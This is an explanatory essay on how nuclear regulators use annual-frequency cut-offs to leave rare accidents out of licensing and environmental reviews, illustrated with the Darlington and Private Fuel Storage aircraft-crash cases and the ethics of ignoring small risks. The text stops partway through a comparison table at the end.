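# Probability cut-offs and staged review for rare catastrophic accidents in licensing

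## What does it mean to screen an accident out of a licence review?

Before a regulator approves a nuclear power plant, it has to decide which accidents to study. It cannot study every one, because an objector can always think of another. Regulators commonly solve this with a probability cut-off. They assess accidents they expect more often than once in a million years, and leave rarer ones out of the assessment that comes before approval. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) did this in 2013 for the Darlington plant near Toronto, whose owner wanted to refurbish four reactors and run them for roughly another 30 years (Gleason 2016, a judgment of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal).

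The number in such a rule is a cut-off, a fixed annual frequency below which analysts leave an accident out of the assessment. They call this screening out, and it usually happens before anyone has worked out what harm the accident would do. The finished assessment then contains only a finding that the accident is rare, with no estimate of how much land it would contaminate or how many people would have to leave.

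### What "one in a million a year" means

An event's annual frequency is the average number of times it happens in a year. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a plant that loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years on average. Because the losses are random, some come close together and others are separated by long gaps. A plant that has gone 20 years without a loss is no more likely to have one the next day than it was on its first day.

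A frequency of one accident in a million years is easier to interpret when converted into the chance of an accident during the reactor's operating life, which is far shorter than a million years. If the frequency (λ) stays constant and one event does not make another more likely, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). When λT is below about 0.1, this chance is approximately λT. At one in a million a year, the chance over 30 years is therefore about 30 in a million, or 3 in 100,000. The approximation fails for common events. For the power losses above, it gives a 100 per cent chance of at least one loss in 20 years, while the full formula gives 63 per cent.

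The conversion assumes the plant stays the same, but plants age and their owners modify them. It also covers only one reactor. If 400 reactors each carried this risk independently for 30 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1.2 per cent.

### How analysts reach the number

These accidents are too rare to count, so analysts estimate their frequency from events that happen often enough to count. The method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. The analyst first picks the outcome to avoid, typically damage to the reactor core, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe. For each one, the analyst estimates a frequency, works out which combinations of further failures would end in core damage, and multiplies the frequency by the probability of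 those failures. The analyst then adds the results for every chain of events that ends in core damage to get its total frequency.

Take an invented plant:

1. It loses grid power once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year.
2. In one such case out of 1,000, all the emergency diesel generators fail to start.
3. The crew then has a few hours to connect a portable pump, and fails one time in 100.

Multiplying, 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000005, or one in two million a year.

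That is a single chain, or accident sequence. Real models have thousands of them, sometimes millions. Suppose the invented plant has just one other route to core damage, in which a pipe breaks (6 in 10,000 a year), the cooling pumps fail (1 in 100), and so does their backup (1 in 10). This chain has a probability of 0.6 in a million a year, and the first has 0.5 in a million. Each is below one in a million, but their sum, 1.1 in a million, is above it. Whether an accident falls under a cut-off can therefore depend on whether the analyst compares the cut-off with single chains or with their sum.

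To estimate the failure probabilities, analysts draw the chains as event trees, which branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. For each branch they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of broken parts that would disable the safeguard. Failure rates for pumps and valves come from operating records, and specialists in human error estimate how often a crew would make a mistake under the conditions of the accident.

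NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the work into three levels. Level 1 gives the frequency of core damage, Level 2 the frequency of a release of radioactivity from the plant, and Level 3 the injuries and contamination that follow. The uncertainty grows at each level, since a release depends on how the containment building behaves and the harm depends on factors such as the wind. The Darlington cut-off applied to accidents that lead to a release, so it tested a Level 2 frequency. An accident whose frequency falls below a cut-off like this gets no Level 3 analysis in that assessment.

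A full calculation gives a spread of possible frequencies because the analysts are unsure of their inputs, and the number they compare with a cut-off summarises that spread. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the analysts think it 90 per cent likely that the true frequency of core damage is between 1 and 100 in a million a year. The median of the whole spread is 10 in a million, but the mean is 27 in a million because the highest frequencies pull it up. NRC guidance uses the mean.

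The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the probabilistic approach in 1967. Part of its appeal was that analysts could treat a wide range of accidents together instead of sorting them into "credible" and "incredible" ones. A probability cut-off reintroduces that sorting, using a numerical threshold.

### Design-basis, severe and common-cause accidents

A design-basis accident is one that the plant must be able to withstand while keeping radiation doses within set limits. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* describes American safety evaluations in which one limit was 25 rem to the whole body for a person who stood at the plant's boundary for two hours. That is roughly the lowest sudden dose whose effects a doctor could detect.

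A severe accident goes further. Several safeguards fail, the core suffers serious damage, and a large release may follow. Severe accidents belong to a wider class that NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. So a judgment about probability has already shaped the plant before any environmental review begins, and a cut-off in that review adds a second one. (Engineers do still analyse accidents beyond the design basis, to learn how much a plant can take.)

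In a common-cause accident, one event, such as an earthquake, disables several safety systems or several reactors at once. The term refers to how the accident starts, whatever its size. In 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

Multiplying along a chain only works if each probability takes account of everything that has already gone wrong, so common causes can change the result a great deal. At the invented plant, an earthquake strong enough to bring down the grid might come once in 10,000 years. Half the time it would also wreck the diesel generators, and on a damaged site the crew would fail with the portable pump one time in ten. The frequency of this chain would then be 5 in a million a year. The earthquake is 500 times rarer than an ordinary power loss, yet this chain is ten times more frequent than the first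 one. An analyst who kept the old figure of 1 in 1,000 for generator failure would have put this chain far below the cut-off.

### The environmental assessment and the safety licence

A large nuclear project usually goes through two examinations. The first is an environmental assessment, a public study of the project's likely effects. The Canadian statute that governed the Darlington refurbishment required this assessment "before irrevocable decisions are made". The second is a more technical review for the safety licence. The regulator's staff check the design, the operator and the safety analysis against detailed requirements, and the regulator decides whether to grant the licence.

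Different bodies can also make the two decisions. According to CNSC's *How environmental reviews work*, for the largest new projects in Canada a panel collects information, holds public hearings and reports to the environment minister. The federal cabinet must then determine whether the project is in the public interest before the panel, acting for the CNSC, decides on the licence. The politicians work from the panel's report, which won't describe the effects of an accident that the assessment left out. In smaller cases the regulator may make both decisions itself, as the CNSC did for the Darlington refurbishment.

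Bill C-39, now before the Canadian Senate, would move this boundary. The House of Commons passed it by 169 votes to 153 on 3 December 2026, according to NetNewsLedger's *Commons passes major projects bill amid Indigenous and environmental concerns* (2026). Mondaq's *Bill C-39 Aims To Speed Up Federal Reviews And Project Decisions* summarises the version that the government tabled in September. Under that version, the CNSC would run the impact assessment for nuclear projects, and the cabinet would decide only where the CNSC's report found that the effects may be significant. An accident that the CNSC had screened out could hardly contribute to such a finding, so screening could affect whether elected politicians make the decision at all.

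Countries differ in which review covers severe accidents. In the American practice described in the NRC statement, the safety evaluation dealt with design-basis accidents, and the environmental documents for the newest plants covered a range of releases, including severe ones. At Darlington, the CNSC left the rarest accidents out of the environmental assessment and said it would consider them during licensing.

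Licensing happens in steps. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists the usual stages in a plant's life as siting, design, construction, commissioning (testing the finished plant), operation and decommissioning. A regulator can set "hold points", where work stops until the regulator consents. Canada issues separate licences to prepare a site and to construct, operate, decommission and abandon a plant, though its regulator, the CNSC, may combine some of them.

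The regulator has different information at each licensing step. Under CNSC's *Licensing Process for Class I Nuclear Facilities and Uranium Mines and Mills*, an application to prepare a site must include facts about earthquakes, floods and the number of people who live nearby, but it does not need a detailed design. The applicant submits the design and a preliminary safety analysis with the application to construct. The environmental assessment comes at the beginning and must cover the whole life of the project, so it takes place when people know least about the facility but can most easily change its location or decide not to build it.

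Staged review is approval in successive steps, each with its own assessment. Deferral is leaving a question that arises at one step for a later one.

### What a court does

People who object to a regulator's decision can ask a court for judicial review. Under the standard Gleason applied, the court asks whether the decision is justified, transparent and intelligible, and whether the facts and the law can support the result. If they cannot, the court usually sends the matter back for the regulator to decide again. The judge does not repeat the licensing hearing or decide whether the plant is safe.

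Deference is the court's practice of accepting an expert agency's judgment unless it is unreasonable. Gleason deferred heavily to the CNSC, reasoning that a nuclear regulator is much better placed than a judge to determine which accidents are likely and how to study them. The judgment quotes an earlier ruling that a court should not act as an "academy of science". Objectors must show a serious failure, such as the regulator skipping a part of the project that the statute required it to assess, acting in bad faith, or making a central finding with no regard to the evidence. Showing that the regulator could have done a better analysis or given more weight to some report is not enough.

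When a court upholds a cut-off, it finds that the regulator had reasons and evidence a court could accept. It does not make its own estimate of the risk, so a reader can learn fairly little about the accident from the judgment.

### Unlikely, ignorable or deferrable

Disputes about screening often confuse whether an accident is unlikely with whether a regulator may ignore it. The first is a factual question about a plant and its site, and the evidence for answering it comes from models and operating records. The second is a question of law and values, which the accident's frequency alone cannot settle. A chance of 3 in 100,000 over a plant's life may be acceptable if the accident would close the plant for a year, but many people would want to know more if it would force a city to evacuate.

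Whether the question can wait depends on what the builder and the government will have fixed by then, and on whether the later decision-maker will still be able to refuse. Waiting for the construction licence makes sense if the harm depends mostly on the design of a valve, because reviewers can examine the valve at that stage, but it is much harder to defend if the harm depends mostly on how many people live downwind, since the site will already have been chosen.

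A regulator can answer one of these questions and appear to have answered another. At Darlington, the CNSC said it had excluded some accidents because they were rare, but it also told objectors that it would consider such accidents at the licensing stage. If an accident needs to be considered later, its rarity is not a good enough reason to ignore it, and the regulator still has to explain why the later stage is soon enough.

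## How is a probability cut-off chosen and applied?

Regulators began leaving accidents out of reviews before they could calculate how rare those accidents were. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, judged a reactor site by the worst accident that its engineers considered "credible". They estimated the radiation doses from that accident and did not analyze worse ones. They used engineering judgment to decide which accidents were credible, and did not have to estimate how often one would happen.

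In 1971 the AEC proposed sorting accidents into nine classes for environmental reviews. Class 8 covered design-basis accidents, and Class 9 covered severe ones. The AEC accepted that a Class 9 accident could do great harm, but told applicants they need not discuss one because it was so improbable. It gave no figure for the probability. The NRC withdrew the scheme in 1980, a year after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

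### From "credible" to one in ten million

American siting rules required an "extremely low probability" of accidents that release large amounts of radioactivity. Reviewers had to decide what this meant for hazards outside the plant, such as an explosion at a chemical works or an aircraft crash. In a 1973 report on reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff had already suggested a target of one in a million a year for all serious accidents at a reactor combined, with a tenth of that allotted to failures to shut down.

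The NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents*, a chapter of its 1975 manual for staff who review licence applications, uses the same figure of one in ten million a year. A plant's designers had to allow for a type of outside accident if it was estimated to expose people to radiation doses above the siting guidelines more often than that. Nearby explosions could therefore be far more frequent without the designers having to allow for them, if the plant was likely to survive them. The NRC used the same test for aircraft crashes.

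Because reviewers would often lack the data for an accurate calculation, the chapter also allowed a second, looser figure. A cautious estimate of about one in a million a year was acceptable if reasonable qualitative arguments showed that the realistic figure was lower. The NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981), a revision of the chapter, kept both figures. In practice, for estimates between the two figures, which were a factor of ten apart, the outcome depended on qualitative arguments as well as the calculation.

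None of this is binding law. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2010) states that applicants do not have to comply with it, but they must identify where they depart from it and show that their alternative satisfies the regulations.

### Other cut-offs

Yucca Mountain is the ridge in Nevada where the US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel. The repository's regulation requires the Department of Energy to leave out of its long-term safety assessment any event with less than one chance in 100 million a year. This cut-off is far lower than the reactor figures, but a repository has to work for far longer than a reactor. Over 10,000 years, an event at this cut-off has a chance of one in 10,000. At one in a million a year, the chance would be about one in 100. The Department's experts estimated the frequency of molten rock breaking into the repository at between one and two in 100 million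 a year, just above the cut-off, so the Department had to include this volcanic event in its assessment.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses several frequency cut-offs in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. The operator can leave a fault inside a plant out of the design-basis analysis if it starts less often than about once in 100,000 years, but still has to consider it in the probabilistic risk assessment and in planning for severe accidents. The operator can leave a whole type of hazard out of the fault analysis if its total frequency is demonstrably below once in ten million years.

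For advanced reactors, the NRC in 2020 endorsed NEI 18-04, a guide written by the American industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The guide replaces the single cut-off with bands. The first band covers accidents expected more than once in 100 years, the second those down to once in 10,000 years, and the third those down to once in 2 million years. The rarer the accident, the higher the dose the plant's designers may allow. Analysts keep even rarer accidents in the risk model and check them for a sudden jump in harm just below the lowest band. Before they place an accident below that band, they look at the upper end of the uncertainty range for its frequency (the 95th percentile) as well as the mean.

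NEI 18-04 remains voluntary, and applicants now have another optional route in Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for commercial reactors. The NRC affirmed Part 53 on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The NRC issued the rule during a wholesale revision of its regulations ordered by the president, so the American figures may change again.

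| Where it applies | Cut-off, per year | What the frequency counts | What follows below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hazards to US reactors | About 1 in 10 million | Doses above the siting guidelines, for each type of accident | Designers need not allow for it, if the hazards together are also rare enough |
| Private Fuel Storage, Utah | 1 in a million | An accident that releases radiation above set limits | Designers need not allow for it |
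| Yucca Mountain | 1 in 100 million | An event or process affecting the repository | The long-term assessment must leave it out |
| UK, faults inside a plant | About 1 in 100,000 | The fault that starts an accident | It leaves the design-basis analysis but stays in other analyses |
| UK, hazards | 1 in 10 million | All hazards of one general type | It may leave the fault analysis |
| NEI 18-04 | 5 in 10 million | A family of similar accident sequences, per plant | It stays in the risk model as a check |

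### Why the unit matters

These figures cannot be ranked by size alone because they refer to different events. Britain's figure of one in 100,000 refers to the start of an accident, before any safeguard acts. If the safeguards then failed one time in 1,000, the resulting release would have a frequency of one in 100 million. The Darlington cut-off of one in a million applied to the release itself.

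The frequencies of separate hazards add up, as those of accident sequences do. The NRC gives its reviewers the example of a reactor exposed to damaging shock waves from a nearby factory, a railway, a road and a shipping lane, each with a frequency of about one in ten million a year. Each hazard might be acceptable alone, but the total may be high enough that the designers have to strengthen the plant.

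An analyst can also make any accident look rare by describing it in enough detail. Suppose earthquakes that could damage a repository have a frequency of one in a million a year. If the analyst divides them into 200 groups by strength and location, the groups average one in 200 million a year, and all 200 could fall below the Yucca Mountain cut-off. In its guidance for the repository, the NRC warns against defining scenarios this narrowly. Its regulation groups all possible starting events with the same natural cause, so the full range of credible earthquakes forms one class. The British test for a general type of hazard gives similar protection.

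The same problem arises with reactors. Suppose a site has four reactors, each with a 0.4 in a million chance per year of a large release. Each reactor passes a cut-off of one in a million per year, but if the accidents are independent, the site's total frequency is 1.6 in a million, which would fail. People who live nearby are exposed to all four reactors. NEI 18-04 counts sequences per plant, and a plant can contain several reactor modules, so analysts who use it also have to include accidents that affect more than one module.

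### Private Fuel Storage: the chance of a crash

Private Fuel Storage, a group of electricity companies, wanted to keep spent fuel on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. The fuel would sit in sealed steel canisters, each inside a cask of concrete and steel, with up to 4,000 casks in the open. F-16 fighter jets flew down the valley about 7,000 times a year on their way to a military training range. The state of Utah opposed the project, and the dispute over the jets went to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three judges within the NRC.

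The NRC's staff first used simple tests of distance and traffic to rule out most other aircraft. Under one test, an airport more than 10 miles away is acceptable if it has fewer yearly take-offs and landings than 1,000 times the square of the distance in miles. The limit for Salt Lake City's airport, 50 miles away, was therefore 2.5 million, and it had about 385,000, according to the NRC's *Accidents at Nearby Sites* (2001). The F-16s failed the equivalent test for military routes, which allows no more than 1,000 flights a year within five miles, so they needed a full calculation.

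The cut-off for reactors was one in ten million, but the board thought one in a million was enough for stored fuel. The NRC's commissioners agreed in 2001, reasoning that an accident to a cask would do less harm than an accident to a reactor. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (2003) records that the applicant would apparently have conceded the point under the stricter cut-off and designed for a crash, so the choice of cut-off determined whether the parties argued about probability at all.

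To find the frequency of a crash into the site, the board used the NRC's standard formula:

P = C × N × A / w

C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N the number of flights a year, A the effective area of the site in square miles, and w the width of the flight corridor in miles. The effective area is larger than the ground the casks cover, because a jet comes in at an angle. The parties disputed the values of C, N and w but agreed on A.

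| | Applicant | Utah | NRC staff | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 million miles | 2.736 | 4.10 | 2.736 | 2.736 |
| Flights a year | 5,870 | 7,040 | 3,520 | 7,040 |
| Effective area (square miles) | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 |
| Corridor width (miles) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Crashes into the site, per million years | 2.15 | 7.72 | 1.29 | 4.29 |

The applicant took its crash rate from the ten years to 1998. Utah wanted the rate to cover the F-16's whole service life, including its accident-prone early years, and argued that crashes might rise again as the jets aged. The board found no sign of such a rise and accepted the applicant's rate. It based the number of flights on the most recent year, which was the busiest, because the formula requires cautious inputs. The valley had about ten miles of usable airspace, but the board used six miles because pilots kept away from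 the mountains on one side and restricted airspace on the other.

The staff had halved the number of flights, reasoning that jets on the far side of each formation could not hit the site, but had kept the corridor's full ten-mile width. The board pointed out that removing half the traffic also requires removing the half of the corridor it flies in, so the two corrections cancel out.

All four results were above one in a million. The applicant responded by adding a fifth factor for pilots who steer away from the site before they eject. It argued that a pilot would still have control of the jet in 90 per cent of crashes and would avoid the casks in 95 per cent of those, which would remove 85.5 per cent of crashes from the calculation. This would have reduced the board's own result to about 0.62 in a million, low enough to pass. The board accepted the 90 per cent but rejected the 95 per cent,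 which was based on the opinions of former Air Force officers. Accident reports showed that pilots under stress made mistakes, and the Air Force did not train them to look for particular buildings to avoid.

The staff also argued that one in a million was only a guide to the order of magnitude, and that a result as high as five in a million could pass. The board rejected this argument. It saw no reason why a margin should help only the applicant, since an opponent could equally argue that a result of one in two million was too close to the cut-off to pass.

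The board also could not rely on someone correcting an underestimate later. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down if its surroundings become more dangerous. But the storage site would have taken about 20 years to fill, and the board asked how anyone could empty a full site much faster than that and got no satisfactory answer.

### Private Fuel Storage: the chance of a release

The board had refused the licence for the time being, but left the applicant free to show that a crash would do no serious harm. The applicant set out to show only that most crashes would not break open a canister, and did not try to calculate the doses if one did break. The board would then compare the cut-off with the frequency of crashes that caused a release, rather than the frequency of all crashes. If at least 80 per cent of crashes left the canisters intact, the frequency of a release would be at most 20 per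 cent of the crash frequency of 4.29 in a million, or 0.86 in a million.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005) gives the public version of what followed at a closed 16-day hearing. Engineers first simulated crashes to find a speed and angle at which a canister would survive. Those figures are secret because they could help an attacker. In the worst crash they analysed, the steel stretched at most about an eighth as much as it had when it broke in experiments.

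The applicant then used reports of 57 earlier F-16 crashes to estimate what share of crashes would be less severe than that. About 91 per cent involved a loss of engine power, and in about 63 per cent of those the jet followed the expected glide and hit the ground well below the critical speed. These made up 57 per cent of all the crashes. In about another 10 per cent, the jet stalled and fluttered down slowly. Counting only these two groups, two-thirds of crashes appeared harmless to the canisters. A statistical analysis of speeds and angles raised the proportion to just over 80 per cent.

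Two of the three judges accepted this. They acknowledged that the result was close to the line, but thought the true frequency was lower. The calculation treated every crash as a direct hit, for example, and one expert roughly estimated that this alone made the result five times too high. It also assumed that a jet that hit the ground short of the casks would still be undamaged when it skidded into them. The majority also gave some weight to pilots steering away, although in 2003 the board had found the proposed figure for this unproven.

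Judge Peter Lam, a nuclear engineer, dissented. The applicant's best estimate was 0.74 in a million, 26 per cent below the cut-off of one in a million, and he thought the uncertainties were larger than that margin. Only 15 of the 57 reports recorded the speed of impact, and the applicant had estimated the other speeds from the rest of the data. When the board asked for a calculation using only the 15 recorded speeds, the result was above one in a million, though with a very large statistical error.

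Lam also showed how much the result depended on the curve the analysts drew through the few high-speed crashes. Utah's expert used the individual data points instead of a smooth curve, which raised one component of the result from 0.375 to 0.506 in a million. Lam wrote that this change alone would push the total slightly over the limit. If the whole estimate of 0.74 rose in the same proportion, it would reach 0.998, so it is safer to say that the change would use up nearly the entire margin. The majority replied that the expert could have drawn his steps the other way and got a lower figure, and that a smooth curve was the proper method anyway.

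Lam's other objection concerned the strength of the casks. Utah wanted the board to use a Department of Energy standard for buildings hit by aircraft, under which the steel would count as failed at about one-fortieth of the strain that broke it in experiments. The majority considered this a rule for cautious design, of little use for predicting when steel actually breaks. Lam thought caution was appropriate, given possible flaws in welds and manufacture, and under that standard the facility would fail the test.

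The majority has the stronger argument if the direct-hit assumption really overstated the risk fivefold, because the frequency would then be around 0.17 in a million and Lam's corrections to the crash data would matter much less. But that factor was one witness's rough estimate and was not part of the calculation. The case passed on a calculated frequency just below the cut-off and a judgment that the errors in it mostly overstated the risk. Whether such numbers deserve this much trust depends on how accurate past calculations have been.

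### What counted as the accident

Utah asked the board to reconsider. It argued that a crash could damage the concrete around a canister without breaking the canister itself. The concrete shields people from radiation that passes through the canister wall. Utah said such crashes would be more frequent than those that broke a canister. If they led to doses above the legal limit, the facility would have to withstand them, however rarely a crash would break a canister.

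In its *Memorandum and Order* (2005), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board acknowledged that Utah's argument about shielding had merit in theory, but all three judges found that Utah had raised it too late. At the NRC's *Private Fuel Storage* (2005) hearing, the chairman observed that the word "shielding" had never come up in the conferences that set the issues for the case. Utah's lawyer answered that the applicant had chosen to disprove only that a canister would break, and that this choice could not change the legal standard. The judges suggested that the commissioners could have the question examined outside the hearing. The board's finding of less than one in a million therefore covered only broken canisters. It also excluded deliberate attacks, which the NRC does not consider in such hearings.

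The size of the project also affected the result. The applicant at one point proposed starting with 336 casks, a smaller target that might have brought the crash frequency below the cut-off without any study of the canisters. The board rejected this on procedural grounds. Assessing a project in small enough parts would let almost anything pass. Divided among 4,000 casks, the board's original figure of 4.29 in a million comes to about one in a billion per cask. The NRC granted the licence in 2006, but the facility was never built.

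### Practical elimination

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* covers everything from normal operation to "design extension conditions", which are accidents beyond the design basis that designers must still plan for. The IAEA expects designers to have "practically eliminated" accidents that would release so much radioactivity, or release it so early, that emergency measures could not protect people in time. Designers can show either that such an accident is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

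A low calculated probability is not enough to satisfy the second option. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association stated in 2013 that a designer cannot claim practical elimination solely because an accident falls below a general numerical cut-off. The designer should adopt any further safety measures that are reasonably practicable, even when the calculated frequency is already very low. Under the IAEA's 2024 guidance on practical elimination, designers should also provide engineering evidence alongside the calculation. For a pressure vessel that must not burst, this evidence would cover the quality of the steel, inspections during manufacture and checks while the plant runs.

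Probability still matters, because somebody has to judge what "extremely unlikely" means, and regulators often use figures to help them decide. The main difference is what happens after an accident falls below the cut-off. Under the test in Utah, the applicant had no further duty once the majority accepted its figure. Under the European standard, a designer would also have to ask whether an affordable barrier could stop a jet from reaching the casks. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board had two such barriers in mind, an earth bank and a line of poles and cables, but could only suggest them to the parties as a possible settlement.

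## What could justify ignoring accidents below a fixed probability?

If every calculated frequency is correct, a regulator that leaves out an accident with a frequency of 0.5 in a million a year knows exactly how rare it is and has only to decide whether ignoring it is right. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this question in terms of the *de minimis* principle, which allows a decision maker to ignore a risk that is small enough. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

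Ignoring a risk differs from accepting one. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, give the example of a medicine with a high risk of side effects, which people may still accept because the expected benefit is greater. These people have weighed the risk, which a regulator who screens out an accident never does. So someone can oppose cut-offs and still think that society should run many small risks, including those of nuclear power.

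### The case for a fixed line

Assessment takes time and money, and the list of conceivable accidents is endless, as courts have also said when upholding cut-offs. Nobody gets the plant's benefits during the review. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, point out that avoiding a risk also causes losses, since the technology might have replaced something more dangerous. They think regulators should minimise the combined losses from risks and from avoiding them.

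This shows that a review has to stop somewhere, but not that the regulator should use a frequency to decide where. The regulator could instead stop at a given amount of expected harm, or when the next study would cost more than it could be worth.

Ignoring small risks is also ordinary behaviour. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook deciding whether to drive to the shops for a missing ingredient, who probably won't consider the chance of killing someone on the way. Following a rule that counts every possibility can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he means it and can do it, and several billion people would die, the expected loss from refusing is several deaths, so under the rule you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call theories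 that accept such conclusions fanatical, and Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that reflection strengthens the conviction that they are wrong.

The stranger example gives little support to a cut-off of one in a million a year for a reactor. Over 30 years, that comes to 3 in 100,000, which is 30,000 times the stranger's one in a billion. The two probabilities also differ in kind. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates low objective chances from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. A correct accident frequency is an objective chance, while the probability of the stranger's threat looks like a degree of belief of that sort.

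It is awkward to draw a line even at extremely small probabilities. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) compares a policy that is certain to save one life with one that has a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million. The second is clearly better. A third policy, which reduces the chance by the same tiny proportion but would save enormously more lives, seems better again. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of success is below one in a million. Anyone who ignores chances that small has to say that one of the steps made things worse, though it looked just like the others.

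A fixed line has practical advantages, however. Applicants know in advance what they will have to study, and the regulator can treat similar applicants alike. A fixed line can also help the regulator refuse unjustified exceptions, as the licensing board did in the Private Fuel Storage case when the NRC's staff wanted to accept a result of five in a million.

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, doubts that numerical cut-offs constrain officials very much. A calculated probability is far harder to check than whether a car is going 55 miles an hour, because the parties can dispute the inputs. In Utah, the cut-off stayed in place, but the parties argued over the estimates that fell above or below it.

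Another argument for cut-offs is psychological. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and too little on how likely it is. For example, they may not be willing to pay twice as much to reduce a 1 in 100,000 risk of a gruesome cancer as to reduce a 1 in 200,000 risk. If so, public pressure can push governments into expensive regulation of remote dangers and away from addressing likelier ones. Sunstein wants institutions to restrain policies that rest on ungrounded fears, and a cut-off would do that by keeping the most frightening accidents out of the hearing.

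But as Sunstein acknowledges, people can also neglect probability in the other direction, treating a risk as nonexistent when its chance over a lifetime is far from trivial. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt argue that, when the expected number of deaths is the same, people usually take more care over deaths they can predict than over deaths that depend on an unlikely event. If they are right, rare catastrophes may already get too little attention. The natural remedy for probability neglect is to show readers the probability and the harm together, but a cut-off leaves out the harm.

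### A rule of thumb, at most

Adler begins with an imaginary official who cannot see the future but can calculate without effort or limit. On the standard theory, this official chooses the option with the highest expected welfare. For a plant with one possible accident, of probability p, that is:

expected welfare = p × A + (1 − p) × B

Expected welfare is p × A + (1 − p) × B, where p is the probability of the accident, A is the welfare expected if it happens, and B is the welfare expected if it does not. As p falls, the accident counts for less, but the decline is smooth, with no break at one in a million. Ignoring the accident means setting p to zero, which leaves B. The resulting error is p × (B − A), the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A cut-off depends only on p, so it cannot show that this error is small.

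Adler argues that a risk's benefits can excuse imposing it, but its small size alone cannot. This counts against a rights-based argument for the cut-off, which holds that a person exposed to a one-in-ten-million risk of death has nothing to complain about. In Adler's example, one person plays Russian roulette on another for thrills, using a bomb with exactly that chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim. Producing electricity is a much better reason than thrills to impose a risk, but the regulator still has to weigh the benefits of the electricity against the risk.

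Real officials can't do the full calculation. Ignoring rare accidents saves them work, and this may outweigh the occasional bad decision it causes. Adler accepts this as only a potential justification, since tossing a coin would save even more work. Whoever defends a particular cut-off has to show that it saves enough effort and causes few enough mistakes. But Adler points out that to learn whether the shortcut is worth taking in a given case, the official would have to do the calculation it was supposed to avoid. He thinks decision theory has no accepted solution to this problem.

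A licensing agency applies the same probability cut-off to many similar plants, so it could partly test the cut-off by fully analysing the excluded accidents at a few of them. If the results would not have changed any decision, the agency would have evidence for its cut-off. The sample would need to include plants near large cities, where the excluded accidents could do the most harm.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that some cut-offs fail even as shortcuts. They imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are alike, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. A rule that ignores this risk ranks the paints as equal, although the safe one can never turn out worse and might turn out better. Such a rule would also let a regulator skip a precaution that cost nothing.

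This objection only works against rules that discard small risks completely. A rule that treats them more lightly can still favor the safer paint. The Western European regulators' policy on practical elimination treats small risks this way.

### One death and 100,000 deaths

Two possible accidents at a plant might each have a frequency of 0.5 in a million a year. One would kill a single worker, and the other would eventually kill 100,000 people. A cut-off of one in a million a year excludes both.

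The expected loss is 0.0000005 deaths a year from the first accident and 0.05 from the second. Over 30 years, the second comes to 1.5 deaths. If the government values preventing a death at $6 million, a figure Adler uses in an example, then preventing the smaller accident for 30 years is worth about $90, and preventing the larger one about $9 million. A $2 million filter that prevented the larger accident would be worth far more than it cost, but a regulator who had screened the accident out would have no reason to look for one. The same regulator would fully assess an accident that would kill one person at a frequency of two in a million a year, although its expected loss is 25,000 times smaller than the larger accident's.

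A cut-off also hides differences in severity among the excluded accidents. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that people who ignore unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a bad outcome and an equally unlikely but much worse one. An applicant could move a plant from an empty coast to the edge of a city without having to say anything more about the excluded accidents.

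Outside nuclear licensing, the tolerable probability often depends on the harm. According to Helmreich and Pritchard's *Against the Odds*, the standard test in negligence law is whether the probability of harm was low enough given the harm's severity and the burden of preventing it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects examples from engineering. An American building standard sets the target probability of sudden, widespread failure at about five in a million per year for a storage shed and one in ten million for a hospital. US dam guidelines include a line on which the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so that expected deaths per year stay the same. These standards determine which risks a builder may accept, but a regulator could use a line of the same shape to decide which accidents to study.

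The table compares a fixed cut-off with a sloping one that allows 0.001 expected deaths a year, a limit chosen only for illustration.

| Deaths in the accident | Fixed cut-off, per year | Sloping cut-off, per year |
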